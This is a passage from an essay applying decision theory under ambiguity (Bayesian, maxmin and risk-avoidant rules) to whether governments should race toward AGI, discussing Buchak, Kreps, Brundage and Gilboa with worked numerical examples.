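A decision-maker can also be cautious with a single prior. Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, distinguishes two reasons to focus on bad scenarios, ambiguity aversion and risk-avoidance. Ambiguity aversion means treating uncertain probabilities as if they were unfavourable, while risk-avoidance means giving worse outcomes extra weight even when the probabilities are known. Buchak argues that risk-avoidance is the better foundation for both Rawls's theory of justice and the precautionary principle, because it picks out the ethical facts that should matter to people who hold those views.

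To see the difference, take the midpoints of the running example as known odds. The race then has an 84.5 per cent chance of ending in at least conquest, worth 0.2, and a 46.5 per cent chance of ending in dominance, which adds another 0.8. Ordinary expected utility multiplies each gain by its chance and gives 0.541. A risk-avoidant chooser might square the chances first:

0.2 × 0.845² + 0.8 × 0.465² = 0.32.

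She would take the share even if inspections established these odds beyond doubt, whereas a maxmin government would then start racing. For someone whose real objection to the race is that it stakes too much on a gamble, her reasoning explains the choice more accurately than doubt about the odds does. But accepting it means giving up the claim that the share is the better choice because the odds are unknown.

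### Whether speed would end the ambiguity

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps favours a quick and fairly open race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) because she thinks it would end the ambiguity sooner. By AGI she means a system that can reason, learn and plan across many fields. She compares the years before AGI with the early nuclear age, when uncertainty between Washington and Moscow contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. In 2025 she expected the period before AGI to last another 15 to 30 years unless development sped up.

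She also thinks AGI could help governments understand each other. They could use it to simulate how a rival might interpret a blockade or sanctions, and to spot consequences they had missed. Each country would keep its own system but could share methods for testing the forecasts. She argues that even if the systems began to resemble one another, this would be an advantage, because adversaries would then expect similar results from the same move.

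A maxmin government would compare the fast and slow routes by judging each under its own worst prior. It does not dislike ambiguity for its own sake. As an illustration, the slow route might take 20 years and the fast one five, with some risk of a disastrous war or accident each year.

| Route | Yearly risk | Total risk at the lowest | Total risk at the midpoint | Total risk at the highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
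| Slow, 20 years | 1 to 2% | 18% | 26% | 33% |
| Fast, 5 years | 1 to 10% | 5% | 25% | 41% |

A Bayesian who used the midpoints would narrowly prefer the fast route. A maxmin government would take the slow one because it knows less about the fast route's dangers. It would switch if it could rule out a yearly risk above about 7.8 per cent on the fast route.

Kreps's conditions are meant to provide that kind of assurance. She assumes that governments can observe signs of progress, such as test results and the computing power in use, and she suggests tracking chips and energy use to check them. She admits that a state that opens up while its rival stays secret may be at a disadvantage. A maxmin government would want that problem solved before it sped up, because a fast and secretive race combines the two dangers.

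She also wants states to treat AGI as shared infrastructure, which is different from racing for dominance. Two governments could sign a settlement and still develop AGI quickly together. Brundage, in the same collection, expected systems that match people at work done on a computer by the end of 2027 unless someone made a serious effort to prevent it. If he is right, the ambiguous period will be short anyway, so there is less to gain by shortening it further.

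### Deciding for other people

So far we have assumed that the government has one set of priors, one utility scale and one attitude to ambiguity, but it acts for millions of people who differ in all three. Differences in priors are the easiest to handle, since the government can decide how much weight each opinion deserves and whether one dissenter should have a veto. Differences in attitude to ambiguity are harder, because evidence cannot resolve them.

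In the running example, two citizens can accept the same evidence and still disagree about whether to race. Suppose one gives the evidence's imprecision a weight of 0.1, on the scale that Gajdos and colleagues use, and the other gives it 0.4. The first rates the race at 0.533 and wants to run it, while the second rates it at 0.458 and wants the share. A government that averaged their weights would rate the race at 0.496 and choose the share, but a slightly lower average weight would reverse the decision. Nothing in the theory suggests that averaging is the right way to represent them. Gilboa and colleagues, in their 2010 paper on objective and subjective rationality, accept that culture or personality may affect which axioms people find convincing.

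Leaders may also gain more from victory than the people they govern. Suppose dominance is worth 1 to a leader but only 0.6 to an ordinary citizen, because most of the power and much of the wealth stay at the top. Both assign the same values to the other outcomes. At the midpoints, the race is worth 0.541 to the leader and 0.355 to the citizen. Both are Bayesians with the same beliefs, yet the leader would race and the citizen would settle. Even under the most favourable prior, the race is worth only 0.515 to the citizen. They disagree because their payoffs differ, not because of ambiguity, so the citizen needs a say in the decision more than a decision rule.

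An official who gambles with other people's lives owes them reasons they could accept, though a person may gamble with her own future for reasons nobody else shares. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler give the example of a health official who must decide whether to give newborn babies a vaccine that will prevent some deaths and cause others, in unknown numbers. Whatever she decides, she will have to face bereaved parents, and telling them that she had picked a probability arbitrarily would be a poor answer.

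The same would be true of a government that raced and lost. But the official could not tell the parents much more if she had followed the worst prior, because some babies die either way. Caution is easier to justify in the AI case if the share is secure, because people who miss out on dominance still have good lives. Those who would have preferred to race could still complain that the government gave up something valuable on their behalf. The government can reject this complaint only if it has a moral reason to put protection from ruin ahead of the chance of a larger gain, and the maxmin axioms do not provide one.

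Rawls thought that people choosing the principles of their society should be especially wary of unreliable probability estimates because their choice would bind their descendants. A loss of control could leave no descendants, and it would harm people in countries that never entered the race. If a government owes these people anything, it should count their losses in its utilities before it chooses a decision rule. That would lower the value the government assigns to loss of control, and so raise the break-even probability for both Bayesian and maxmin governments.
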